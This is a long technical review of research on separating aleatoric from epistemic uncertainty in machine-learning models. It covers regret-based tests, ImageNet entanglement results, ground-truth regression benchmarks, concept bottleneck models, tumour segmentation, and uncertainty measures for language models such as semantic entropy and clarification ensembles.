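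Selective prediction and the regret test agree closely on CIFAR-10H because regret made up 69% of the total risk, so regret and total risk ordered the images almost identically. When the DCIC networks were trained on vote shares, regret's median share of the total risk fell from 59% to 37%. On one dataset of tree images, the correlation between the two rankings was then only 0.25, even though the regret ranking was stable across runs. Selective prediction needs only ordinary labels, so it is a convenient substitute for the regret test while much of a model's error is still reducible, but it becomes a poor substitute as the model approaches the Bayes risk.

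All four tests depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't detect the errors of scale described earlier.

The regret test can also penalize a correct epistemic estimate when the forecaster's guess is lucky. If a forecaster who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the coin happens to be fair, the regret is zero. An estimate that correctly reported complete ignorance would then look like a false alarm. Expected regret is still the best score on average over many inputs for someone who doesn't know the truth, but even a perfect Bayesian learner would not usually reach a rescaled area of 0.

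### Votes in place of the truth

A small number of votes can make a perfect forecast look wrong. If the true split is even, the observed share among fifty voters has a standard deviation of 0.07, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 appears to have a log-loss regret of about 0.015 bits. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10H, where one of the dropout networks had an average regret of 0.48 bits. With five voters, the perfect forecast's apparent regret is about 0.17 bits.

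More votes don't help when people are uncertain about a fact that is itself certain. Fifty people may disagree about a tiny, blurred picture of an animal that was certainly a cat. The votes in APPA-REAL concern how old a face looks, so a model that guessed the person's actual age could have high regret. When voters share a mistake, like the two doctors who learned the same wrong rule, the reference shows certainty in the wrong answer. Paplhám and colleagues treat the votes as a benchmark reference, and their regret counts every departure from it, including errors caused by a limited model or imperfect training. This is an advantage over the reference distribution, which leaves out bias.

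There are also few datasets, and some are small. The DCIC collection of MRI scans has only about 250 images outside the test set, and its regret rankings from different training runs were unrelated.

### Choosing labels by the true regret

Active learning tests how well a method estimates regret only if the true regret is an excellent guide to which images to label. Paplhám and colleagues could check this on DCIC and APPA-REAL because both provide votes for the images in the unlabelled pool. On DCIC, they started with 500 labelled images in most cases and, in each of eight rounds, added the 500 on which the network's true regret was highest.

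With one label per image, choosing images by their true regret did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven usable datasets. On the Turkey dataset, for example, average accuracy was 81.7% with random choice, 80.9% with the true regret and 84.3% with the epistemic estimate of a Laplace approximation. When each chosen image came with all its votes, the true regret stayed within 3% of random choice. Standard scores computed from the same network beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons on the real datasets.

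The results were more favourable on the age data. When the networks learned from shares of votes, choosing faces by the true regret gave a lower test error than choosing at random for all fourteen methods. But for ten of them, choosing by the method's own epistemic or total estimate gave an even lower error.

These results fit the formula for the ideal score. The regret measures how wrong the current model is at one input, but a label is valuable for how it changes the model's predictions at other inputs. A picture that the model gets badly wrong may be so unusual that its label would barely improve predictions for other pictures.

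On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues also compared 31 rules for choosing which images to label, using the same kind of network. Under log loss, a rule's active-learning result had a correlation of 0.76 with low regret in the retrained models, but only 0.17 with how well an epistemic estimate ordered that regret. So a good active-learning result mostly indicates that the procedure produced a good model.

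### Controlling risk and regret together

A user may care about both total risk and regret. A clinic might want a system that handles as many cases as possible while keeping its errors low, and also keeping low the errors that a better-informed system would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule for such a user accepts an input when

(1 − λ) A + λ E ≤ τ

where A is the true Bayes risk at the input, E is the true regret, and λ lies between 1/2 and 1.

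The weights come from prices. Accepting an input adds one unit of coverage but uses up A + E of the allowance for risk and E of the allowance for regret. Suppose a unit of risk costs ν and a unit of regret costs μ, both measured in units of coverage. An input is then worth accepting when

ν(A + E) + μE < 1

which is the same as νA + (ν + μ)E < 1. Dividing by 2ν + μ makes the weights add up to 1 and gives λ = (ν + μ)/(2ν + μ). If the limit on regret doesn't bind, μ is zero and λ is 1/2, which is selective prediction. If only the limit on regret binds, λ is 1, which is the regret test. Limits on the average risk and regret of the accepted inputs, which is how Paplhám and colleagues state the problem, lead to the same family of rules. For the two photos described earlier, the rule drops the blurred one first when λ is below about 0.54 and the sharp one first when it is above.

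A method with good separate estimates of A and E could serve every such user by changing one weight, without retraining. To measure how close real methods come to this, Paplhám and colleagues calculate the *Pareto gap*. For each combination of coverage, risk and regret that the ideal rules reach, they find the distance to the nearest combination that a method reaches with weighted sums of its two estimates, then average these distances. A gap of 0 is ideal, and a gap of 1 corresponds to random ordering.

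The median gap on CIFAR-10H was 0.27. Using the best weighted sum instead of the method's best single estimate reduced the gap by 6%. On the other datasets, excluding the unreliable MRI collection, the median reduction was between 3% and 9%. Even these small gains are overestimates, because the weights were tuned on the test images.

Most of the datasets could not have shown a large gain, because one score is nearly ideal for every user when the true risk and the true regret order the inputs alike. The true A and E correlated at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, so a strong correlation between a method's two estimates is not by itself a sign of failure. Separate estimates could have helped on a dataset of pig images and on the tree dataset where the two tests gave different results, but those of current methods added little. The weighted sums reduced the gap by only 4% and 9% on these datasets, leaving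 gaps of 0.40 and 0.28.

### When the stand-in is the real job

The older tests are still useful for particular jobs. A hospital that must send every scan from an unknown type of machine to a specialist needs OOD detection, so a method that does this well on realistic scans is a good choice there. A company paying for labels wants accuracy per label, whether or not the score used to choose examples resembles regret. But success at one of these jobs doesn't prove that a method measures ignorance in general. And if the job is detection, there is no reason to prefer an epistemic estimate over any other kind of detector.

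*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* applies this idea to the choice of measure. For selective prediction, total uncertainty worked best when it was based on the same loss used to judge the predictions. For OOD detection with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, mutual information always came first, but its lead over the Brier-based measure was small. When a deep ensemble had to detect house-number images, it scored 0.872 with mutual information, 0.868 with the Brier version and 0.776 with the version based on counting wrong labels. For active learning on small image datasets, the order reversed, and the wrong-label version was best. The suggested explanation is that a new label is most useful where plausible models disagree about the answer itself.

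That last result may not carry over to other settings. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Paplhám and colleagues, a deep ensemble reached an average accuracy of 83.4% with the wrong-label measure and 83.1% with mutual information. A version of dropout that disables connections instead of units reached 76.1% with the wrong-label measure and 77.7% with mutual information. Both differences were much smaller than the gap between the two methods.

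On ImageNet, the *probly* benchmark also ranked methods differently depending on the task. Hofman and colleagues found an ordinary single network highly competitive in selective prediction, while deep ensembles and a credal method clearly beat it at detecting far OOD images. Evidential networks did worse than the single network in selective prediction, though they came first on CIFAR-10H. The benchmarks differ in their images, networks and scoring. Hofman and colleagues scored the accuracy of the accepted predictions, so a weak classifier's mistakes lowered its score. Paplhám and colleagues rescaled each method against its own best possible ordering, which helps a researcher judge the uncertainty scores but is little help to a user choosing which system to deploy.

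## Do the two estimates measure different things in practice?

Two scores are more useful than one only if they sometimes order inputs differently. If pictures with high epistemic scores always have high aleatoric scores too, a user can't tell from the scores whether to collect more labels or accept that a picture is ambiguous. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared the two scores on ImageNet and found them almost interchangeable. The paper counts two estimates as *disentangled* only if each one tracks its own true quantity and correlates little with the other true quantity.

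### Nearly the same ranking on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues added nineteen methods to the same pretrained image classifier, trained each for 50 passes through ImageNet, and repeated the best settings with five random seeds. One method was too unstable on ImageNet, so its results are for CIFAR-10 only. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, among them deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, SNGP, a Laplace approximation and two evidential networks. For these twelve, they computed the usual entropy split and ranked the test images by each part. The rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, depending on the method. Later papers sometimes quote 0.78 as the minimum across all nineteen methods, but the other seven have no second-order distribution to split.

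On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Corrupting the ImageNet test images should raise epistemic uncertainty, but it lowered the correlation only slightly.

Each estimate also worked on the task meant for the other. The aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimate did notably well at predicting which images human labellers disagree about. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of reducing a second-order distribution to one number, and the best one for a task was often not the one that theory recommends.

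The arithmetic of the entropy split probably explains part of this. Suppose two networks give the right label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 on an easy photograph, and 0.8 and 0.6 on a harder one, with the rest of the probability on one other label. The aleatoric part is 0.14 bits for the easy photograph and 0.85 bits for the harder one, and the epistemic part is 0.004 bits for the easy one and 0.035 bits for the harder one. Both parts are close to zero whenever the networks are confident of the same label, so on a dataset with many easy pictures, both will mostly sort the easy ones from the hard ones. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect a related cause, that both estimates come from the same set of network outputs.

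Other researchers had doubted the split before Mucsányi and colleagues measured the problem at a realistic scale. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo had examined how the two estimates interact in 2022, and several groups had published theoretical objections or suggestive plots. But the networks Mucsányi and colleagues tested had been trained to convergence on more than a million images, so there may have been little epistemic uncertainty left to find. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro followed up in 2024 by training on smaller amounts of data.

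### Perhaps the true quantities are correlated too

A high correlation between the two estimates is not a fault if label uncertainty and model uncertainty rise and fall together, and there are good reasons to expect that they do. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has less training data for the images whose labels are most uncertain.

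Noise also slows learning. Suppose a taxi company has recorded 25 trips on each of two routes, a quiet one with a noise variance of 9 and a busy one with a noise variance of 36. The epistemic variance, which is the variance of the 25-trip average around the true mean, is 9/25 = 0.36 on the quiet route and 36/25 = 1.44 on the busy one. If every route had 25 recorded trips, ranking the routes by epistemic variance would give the same order as ranking them by noise, so perfect estimates of the two would have a rank correlation of 1.

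This second reason depends on the loss. Under log loss, with Gaussian forecasts and a known noise level, the epistemic part is ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²), where v is the epistemic variance and σ² the noise variance. This is 0.028 bits for both taxi routes, because v/σ² is 1/25 for each. Similarly, after a thousand coin tosses, the mutual information is about 0.0007 bits both for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 90% of the time. So the effect of noise on learning is a much better reason to expect a correlation between variances than between the entropy-based scores used on ImageNet.

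To estimate how much correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of several human labels per image and kept the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was then at most 0.45 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was highest for SWAG, at 0.39, while SWAG's own two estimates correlated above 0.99. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that correlations of 0.78 or more come from the decomposition formulas rather than from the data.

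The 0.45 is a weak upper bound, however, because it compares human disagreement, which is a ground truth, with only an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If that estimate is inaccurate, it will have a low correlation with human disagreement even if true ignorance has a high one. The calculation also leaves out bias, which Mucsányi and colleagues treat as a separate term. They found that model bias had a rank correlation with human disagreement of 0.45 to 0.52 on ImageNet and above 0.59 on CIFAR-10, where they suspect a fundamental limit on separating the two. When bias counts as part of the regret, the true components can be even more strongly correlated, as in the 0.87 correlation that Paplhám and colleagues found on CIFAR-10H.

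### Comparing estimates with a known truth

Testing whether the two estimates measure different things requires problems in which researchers know the true value of what each is meant to measure. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues built 312 such problems for *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (August 2026). Their target is the *posterior risk*, the expected loss of the forecast a system gives, averaged over every truth still plausible after seeing the data.

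Suppose a system forecasts an 80% chance of heads for a coin that nobody has tossed. Under the Brier score, its posterior risk is 0.68, which has three parts:

- 0.333 is the average noisiness of the coins it could be. This is the aleatoric part.
- 0.167 comes from the spread of plausible coins around their mean of 0.5.
- 0.18 comes from the distance between the forecast of 0.8 and that mean. Wizgall and colleagues call this the *deployment gap*.

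The last two parts make up the epistemic uncertainty, or *posterior excess risk*. Most second-order methods target only the spread, so they leave out the 0.18. Ordinary regret compares the forecast with the true coin, so a lucky guess can make it zero. Posterior excess risk avoids both problems, but it requires a correct posterior, which nobody has for real data.

Wizgall and colleagues therefore kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and replaced the targets with simulated ones. For each task, they drew a true function from a known prior, added noise of a known size, and used Bayes' rule with the same prior to work out which functions remained plausible. The prior was a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees or a small Bayesian neural network. The 13 datasets, three priors, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training inputs give 312 tasks, and they ran each one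 ten times.

The 17 methods tested ranged from Bayesian linear regression to deep ensembles. The rank correlation between a method's estimate and the true value ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. A variational Gaussian process that also models the noise and a version of SNGP with an added noise output did best on both. DEUP and an evidential network did worst. The ranking of the methods changed little across priors, though a method did somewhat better when the truth came from a prior like its own. Every method's epistemic estimate was closer to the posterior variance than to the full posterior excess risk, as expected of methods that miss bias.

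The true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the true noise. Wizgall and colleagues subtract this from the correlation between a method's two estimates and call the difference *excess entanglement*. They repeat the calculation using posterior excess risk instead of posterior variance as the true epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, against posterior variance | Excess, against posterior excess risk |
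|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with an evidential output | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP with a noise output | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

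When epistemic estimates are compared with posterior variance, most methods' two estimates are about as entangled as the true values, and Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than earlier work reported. Every method is too entangled when the comparison is with posterior excess risk, which includes bias, because bias is less related to noise than variance is. Defenders and critics of the split can both find support in this table, depending on whether they think an epistemic estimate should include bias.

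The boosted trees show how a model's design can make the two estimates correlated. An evidential output for regression computes the epistemic variance by dividing the noise variance by a learned amount of evidence, much as the taxi company divides by 25. If the evidence hardly varies between inputs, the two estimates must rank them nearly identically. Small technical choices also affect the correlation. In a deep ensemble, it rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when the networks output the mean divided by the variance instead of the mean itself. A likely reason is that recovering the mean then requires multiplying by the variance, which magnifies the disagreement between networks wherever the noise is large.

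Low entanglement does not show that the estimates are accurate. Replacing the epistemic estimate with a random number would give an excess of −0.42, the lowest on the list, but would give the user no information. In the benchmark, the methods with the least excess entanglement did not have the most accurate estimates either.

Wizgall and colleagues tested only regression, so their results also don't overturn the ImageNet ones. A regression network's outputs for the mean and the noise can vary separately, but a classifier's label probabilities determine both its forecast and its noise estimate. That may be why the correlations here were mostly between 0.33 and 0.57, while the lowest on ImageNet was 0.78. No equivalent benchmark with known posteriors exists yet for classification.

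### Detecting red wine

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether out-of-distribution detection would have identified the same best methods as their main benchmark. They trained every method on the chemical measurements of white wines and used its epistemic estimate to tell red wines from new white ones. Red wines are chemically so different from white ones that distance to the training data alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.982. The best methods in the main benchmark also did very well on this task. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated.

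They then matched the red and white wines so that both groups were equally far from the training data. Distance alone now separated the groups with a score of only 0.537, although a classifier trained on both colours still scored 0.954.

| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP with a noise output | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
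| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |

The deep ensemble ranked first, and agreement with the main benchmark fell to between 0.49 and 0.64. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that detection can't measure the quality of an epistemic estimate, because the choice of unfamiliar data determines which methods score best. The result also counts somewhat against their two best methods. The matched red wines had unusual combinations of measurements, and the reference Gaussian process was more uncertain about them than about the white wines. The two methods' estimates hardly changed, although they had tracked the truth among white wines far better than the ensembles did.

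Limiting how much a network can stretch distances improved some of the estimates themselves. SNGP, which has this limit, had a correlation of 0.65 with the posterior excess risk, against 0.38 for a similar method without it. Wizgall and colleagues added the limit to eight other neural methods. For the four that read uncertainty from a single network's features, the correlation rose by 0.10 or 0.11, and strong ordinary regularisation produced at most half of that gain. The limit made no difference for ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between models.

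### Building the separation in

If both estimates go wrong because they come from the same outputs, a designer can compute them from different sources. Mucsányi and colleagues tried a simple version of this, using the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions as the aleatoric estimate and a Mahalanobis detector as the epistemic one. The detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of each training class. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15, and the detector identified corrupted images better than any other method. But it was also the only method trained on images with that exact kind and strength of corruption, and it lost its advantage when the corruption was one step stronger.

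Two papers from 2026 train a separate part of the network for each kind of uncertainty. Both use *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict properties that people can check, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predict the final label from those properties. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, which makes five sets of concept predictions and takes the variance among them as epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained to predict how much human annotators disagree, estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

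On restaurant reviews, CREDENCE's aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.742 with the share of annotators who could not decide, compared with 0.345 for a deep ensemble. Its epistemic estimate correlated slightly more strongly with mistakes than the ensemble's did (0.251 against 0.201). The version of CREDENCE built on DistilBERT, a small language model, was 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble across all four datasets.

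Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) give each estimate its own parameters and training target in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*. The aleatoric part is trained to predict the entropy of the annotators' votes. For example, if three of five annotators call a concept positive and two are unsure, the target is 0.67 in natural-log units. The epistemic part is trained to predict the size of the model's error on each concept. No training signal passes between the two parts, and the researchers confirmed that the corresponding gradients were exactly zero.

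Across five text datasets, the correlation between the two estimates fell from between 0.75 and 0.84 for standard methods to between 0.05 and 0.08. Part of this came from a penalty that directly punishes correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews was between 0.12 and 0.23, which is still low. Mukherjee and colleagues accept that separate parameters don't guarantee meaningful estimates, and they also tested whether the estimates were useful:

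| | Deep ensemble | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, restaurant reviews | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| Spotting errors, restaurant reviews (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Aleatoric estimate against human disagreement, restaurant reviews | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Spotting errors, clear questions (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Spotting errors, highly ambiguous questions (AUROC) | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The last row is the best evidence that separating the two uncertainties helped with a task. Many questions have several acceptable answers. On the most ambiguous ones, the ensemble's epistemic score was barely better than chance at finding mistakes, while the separate epistemic part was still somewhat useful for this.

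It is less clear that the separation itself caused the gain, because the separate parts had training targets that the ensemble lacked. A model trained to predict annotators' disagreement should predict it better. On three of the five datasets, the aleatoric part was trained on the same kind of vote entropy used to test it. For the two question-answering datasets, the paper's text describes the test measure as independent of training, but a table caption lists it as the training signal.

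The epistemic target is flawed too. If annotators split evenly on a concept and the model correctly forecasts 0.5, its error against any single label is still 0.5, even though it has nothing more to learn. The epistemic part therefore learns something closer to total risk than to regret, as DEUP does without a noise estimate. Total risk is a good score for detecting errors, which may be why the method does well at that task. The flaw also suggests that the two targets should be positively correlated, so a near-zero correlation between the estimates may come more from the penalty than from an accurate separation.

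Mukherjee and colleagues also sorted 500 questions into four groups, according to whether each score was low or high, and proposed a different response to each group. The model's accuracy in the four groups was:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Proposed response | Accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Trust the answer | 76% | 119 |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 66% | 136 |
| Low | High | Send to a human | 83% | 127 |
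| High | High | Abstain | 60% | 118 |

With a standard method, about 79% of the questions fell into the "trust" and "abstain" groups, and Mukherjee and colleagues count their method's more even spread as a practical advantage. But any two uncorrelated scores, even random ones, will fill four groups about evenly if each is cut near the middle. The accuracies also fit the proposed responses poorly, since the model answered best on the questions it would hand to a human. The real test would be to collect data for the second group and see whether accuracy improved more than it would with the same amount of data for the others. The evidence that more data reduces the epistemic estimate is weaker. As the training set grew fourfold, the gradient reaching the epistemic part shrank by 6%, which does not show that the estimate itself shrank.

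### Separate models for outlining tumours

Medical image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scan, offers a fuller test because several specialists often outline the same tumour. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric models were an ordinary network and three that can generate many plausible outlines for one image, including a diffusion model. The epistemic options were an ensemble of five, dropout, two versions of SWAG, and no epistemic method. Nineteen of the twenty combinations were workable, and the researchers trained each of these five times on lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina.

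Christensen and colleagues did not measure correlation. They asked whether the score that ought to suit a task did better than the one that ought not to. Epistemic uncertainty should be best at detecting altered images, and aleatoric uncertainty should be best at showing where specialists disagree. Their measure is

Δ = (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

where U_c is the performance of the suitable score and U_i that of the unsuitable one. It is 0 when the two do equally well. If the epistemic score detects altered images with an AUROC of 0.80 and the aleatoric score manages 0.70, Δ is about 0.08.

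For most combinations and tasks, the score suited to the task did better, unlike in the ImageNet results. Ensembles had the best values of Δ and usually the best performance. But the choice of aleatoric model still affected how well the non-ensemble methods detected altered images, which should not happen if the estimates were separate. Christensen and colleagues also warn that Δ can reflect the task or the size of the network as well as entanglement.

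In every combination with an epistemic component, the average epistemic score was less than a fifth of the average aleatoric score, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric part did not help.

A specialised aleatoric model brought little benefit. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had the best average performance rank on the throat scans and the retinal photographs, and came second to an ensemble of diffusion models on the lung scans. Christensen and colleagues recommend the ordinary ensemble unless the user needs a model that can generate alternative outlines. The ordinary ensemble's two scores come from the same five sets of probabilities, so a designer can get scores that suit different tasks without modelling the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

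## Does the approach carry over to language models?

The ensemble of five networks that did well on tumour scans takes five training runs. Hardly anybody can afford that for a large language model, a network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Users usually have one trained network and no way to retrain it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (September 2026) points out that with a single candidate network there is no disagreement, so the entropy split gives zero mutual information and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even if the model lacks a fact.

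Free text adds two difficulties. First, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, so the probability of a sentence is not the probability of the answer it gives. Second, the true answer probabilities are often undefined. Fifty people can vote on the label of a blurred photograph, but there is no obvious distribution for the request "Name a city in France".

Suppose a model asked to name a French city answers Paris, Lyon, Marseille or Nice, each a quarter of the time. Asked in which French city a minor painter was born, it gives the same four answers equally often. The entropy is 2 bits in both cases. In the first case, every answer is right, and more training would not help. In the second, at least three of the four answers are wrong, and learning one fact would remove the uncertainty. A second-order method should be able to distinguish these cases.

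### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the distribution over groups. If four of ten samples are "Paris", five are "The capital is Paris" and one is "Lyon", the entropy is 1.36 bits over the three strings but 0.47 bits over the two meanings.

This measures total uncertainty, so it is 2 bits for both French questions. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no measure computed only from the model's answer probabilities can separate such cases. For any forecast over K answers, the regret is zero if the true distribution equals the forecast, and at least log K (2 bits for four answers) if the answer the model considers least likely is certain to be correct.

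Semantic entropy has still detected wrong answers well, because the usual tests have one right answer per question. Aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and the regret is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, the right one gets at most a quarter, so the regret is at least 2 bits.

Low entropy is less reassuring, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Its average loss limits how often this happens. Being 99% sure of a wrong answer gives a loss of at least 4.6 nats, so a model with an average loss of 0.3 that is this sure on 80% of questions can be wrong on at most about 8% of those questions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues, however, that these confident errors are the ones that consistency-based methods miss.

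To get true answer distributions for ambiguous questions, Tomov and colleagues took questions from the existing collections AmbigQA and *MAQA* (2024) and counted how often each answer's fact appears in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They then checked how often a method gives the higher score to whichever of two questions has the higher regret. Guessing would be right half the time (0.5). The ranges below cover base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

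| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA) | Several answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Mutual information among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods ranked the regrets in reverse, giving higher uncertainty scores to answers with lower regret. Using a real ensemble doesn't fix this. If three models are asked to name one side of the fire triangle and each is certain of a different side, their mutual information is at its maximum of 1.58 bits, but their average forecast is almost exactly right.

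Wikipedia counts are a debatable ground truth, though. A model that outputs "heat" 98% of the time, and "fuel" and "oxygen" 1% each, has a regret of about 2.75 bits against them, even though all three answers are correct. Some of the failure in the table may therefore be failure to predict something users don't care about.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer. It compares questions in 539 matched sets of three. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer without clarification. The paper tests 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scores each method on how well it picks out bad answers to reject, where 1 is ideal and 0 is random.

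| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

The two drops have opposite causes. When N answers are equally good, each gets a probability of about 1/N, so a correct answer looks uncertain. When a question is vague, models almost never respond with a clarifying question. They consistently answer one interpretation, so their answers look certain. A smaller test on the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only methods that don't need token probabilities, showed the same decline.

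### Repeating an answer in the prompt

The impossibility proof covers a single forecast. A second forecast, made after the model has seen one possible answer, can add information, just as the first toss changed the forecast for the fresh coin but hardly changed it for the worn one. In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied this idea in *iterative prompting*, which repeats a candidate answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes. If a model is asked to name a city in France, repeating "Lyon" in the prompt should not make it reject Paris as another correct answer. If it is asked where the painter was born and has not learned the answer, it may well switch to Lyon.

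Iterative prompting uses the same logic as pair prediction, but Johnson and colleagues' models learned from pairs of answers how far to shift a prediction after seeing one answer. Iterative prompting assumes that an ordinary model already shifts by the right amount. Tomov and colleagues call the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models handle prompts that conflict with what they have learned. Although iterative prompting was designed for questions with several answers, it does no better than semantic entropy in their table.

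Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on single tokens in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. For each of the model's most likely next tokens, they built a prompt consisting of the text, that token, a document separator, and the text again. If one of these prompts made the model nearly certain of the next token, they classified its original uncertainty as epistemic.

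They first checked that a network can learn this behaviour by training a small one on made-up questions. The first digit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or redrawn at random each time. The network copied the answer in its prompt, even a wrong one, when the question had a fixed answer, and ignored it when the answer was random.

Real models gave weaker results. On Wikipedia text, the test used only the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to identify the tokens on which the 30-billion-parameter version was confident, with an AUROC of 0.71. The smaller model's entropy scored 0.56. Without the separating marker, the test also fell to 0.56, perhaps because the marker makes the hint look like a second document that confirms the fact. With Pythia models, the test was barely better than chance.

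### Predicting what a larger model knows

The same paper uses a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is unsure of the next token and the larger one is almost certain, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If both are unsure, the small model's uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the small model's internal activations as input, to predict which case applies.

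The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well by relying only on the small model's uncertainty. To prevent this, separate probes were trained on tokens where the small model's entropy was within a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. A probe trained on Wikipedia still had an AUROC of 0.79 on computer code and 0.81 on proceedings of the European Parliament. These tests left out borderline tokens, and including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%.

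So a model's activations can contain information about the kind of uncertainty even when its forecast does not. The weak probe results in the table from Tomov and colleagues seem to conflict with this, but their probes had a harder task. They had to predict the size of the regret for whole answers, and the two ambiguous collections contain only 468 and 2,553 questions.

Using the larger model as a stand-in has its own flaws. A fact that neither model knows counts as noise, and a confident mistake by the larger model counts as knowledge. The models in these experiments are also several generations old, and a probe for one of today's strongest models would need an even stronger model to supply the labels.

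### Clarifying the question

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) vary the question instead of the model. They had first tried a low-compute imitation of an ensemble, in which GPT-3.5 answered each question with five different sets of worked examples in its prompt. The aleatoric estimate averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

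Their own method has three steps. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question. The model under test answers each version ten times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. The entropy of the averaged answers then splits as follows:

H(average answer) = I(answer; clarification) + average H(answer given a clarification)

This is the ensemble formula with clarifications in place of networks, but the two parts swap roles. Disagreement between the answers to the clarified versions is the aleatoric part, because it comes from the question's ambiguity. The uncertainty within each version is the epistemic part. Suppose the question is "Who is the president of this country?", half the clarifications specify France and half the United States, and the model answers each version correctly and with certainty. The averaged answer distribution has an entropy of 1 bit,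 all of it from the ambiguity.

Hou and colleagues used the aleatoric part to detect ambiguous questions in AmbigQA:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Imitation ensemble, aleatoric part | 0.536 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 |
| Clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model | 0.671 |
| Clarifications by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Clarifications written by people | 0.898 |

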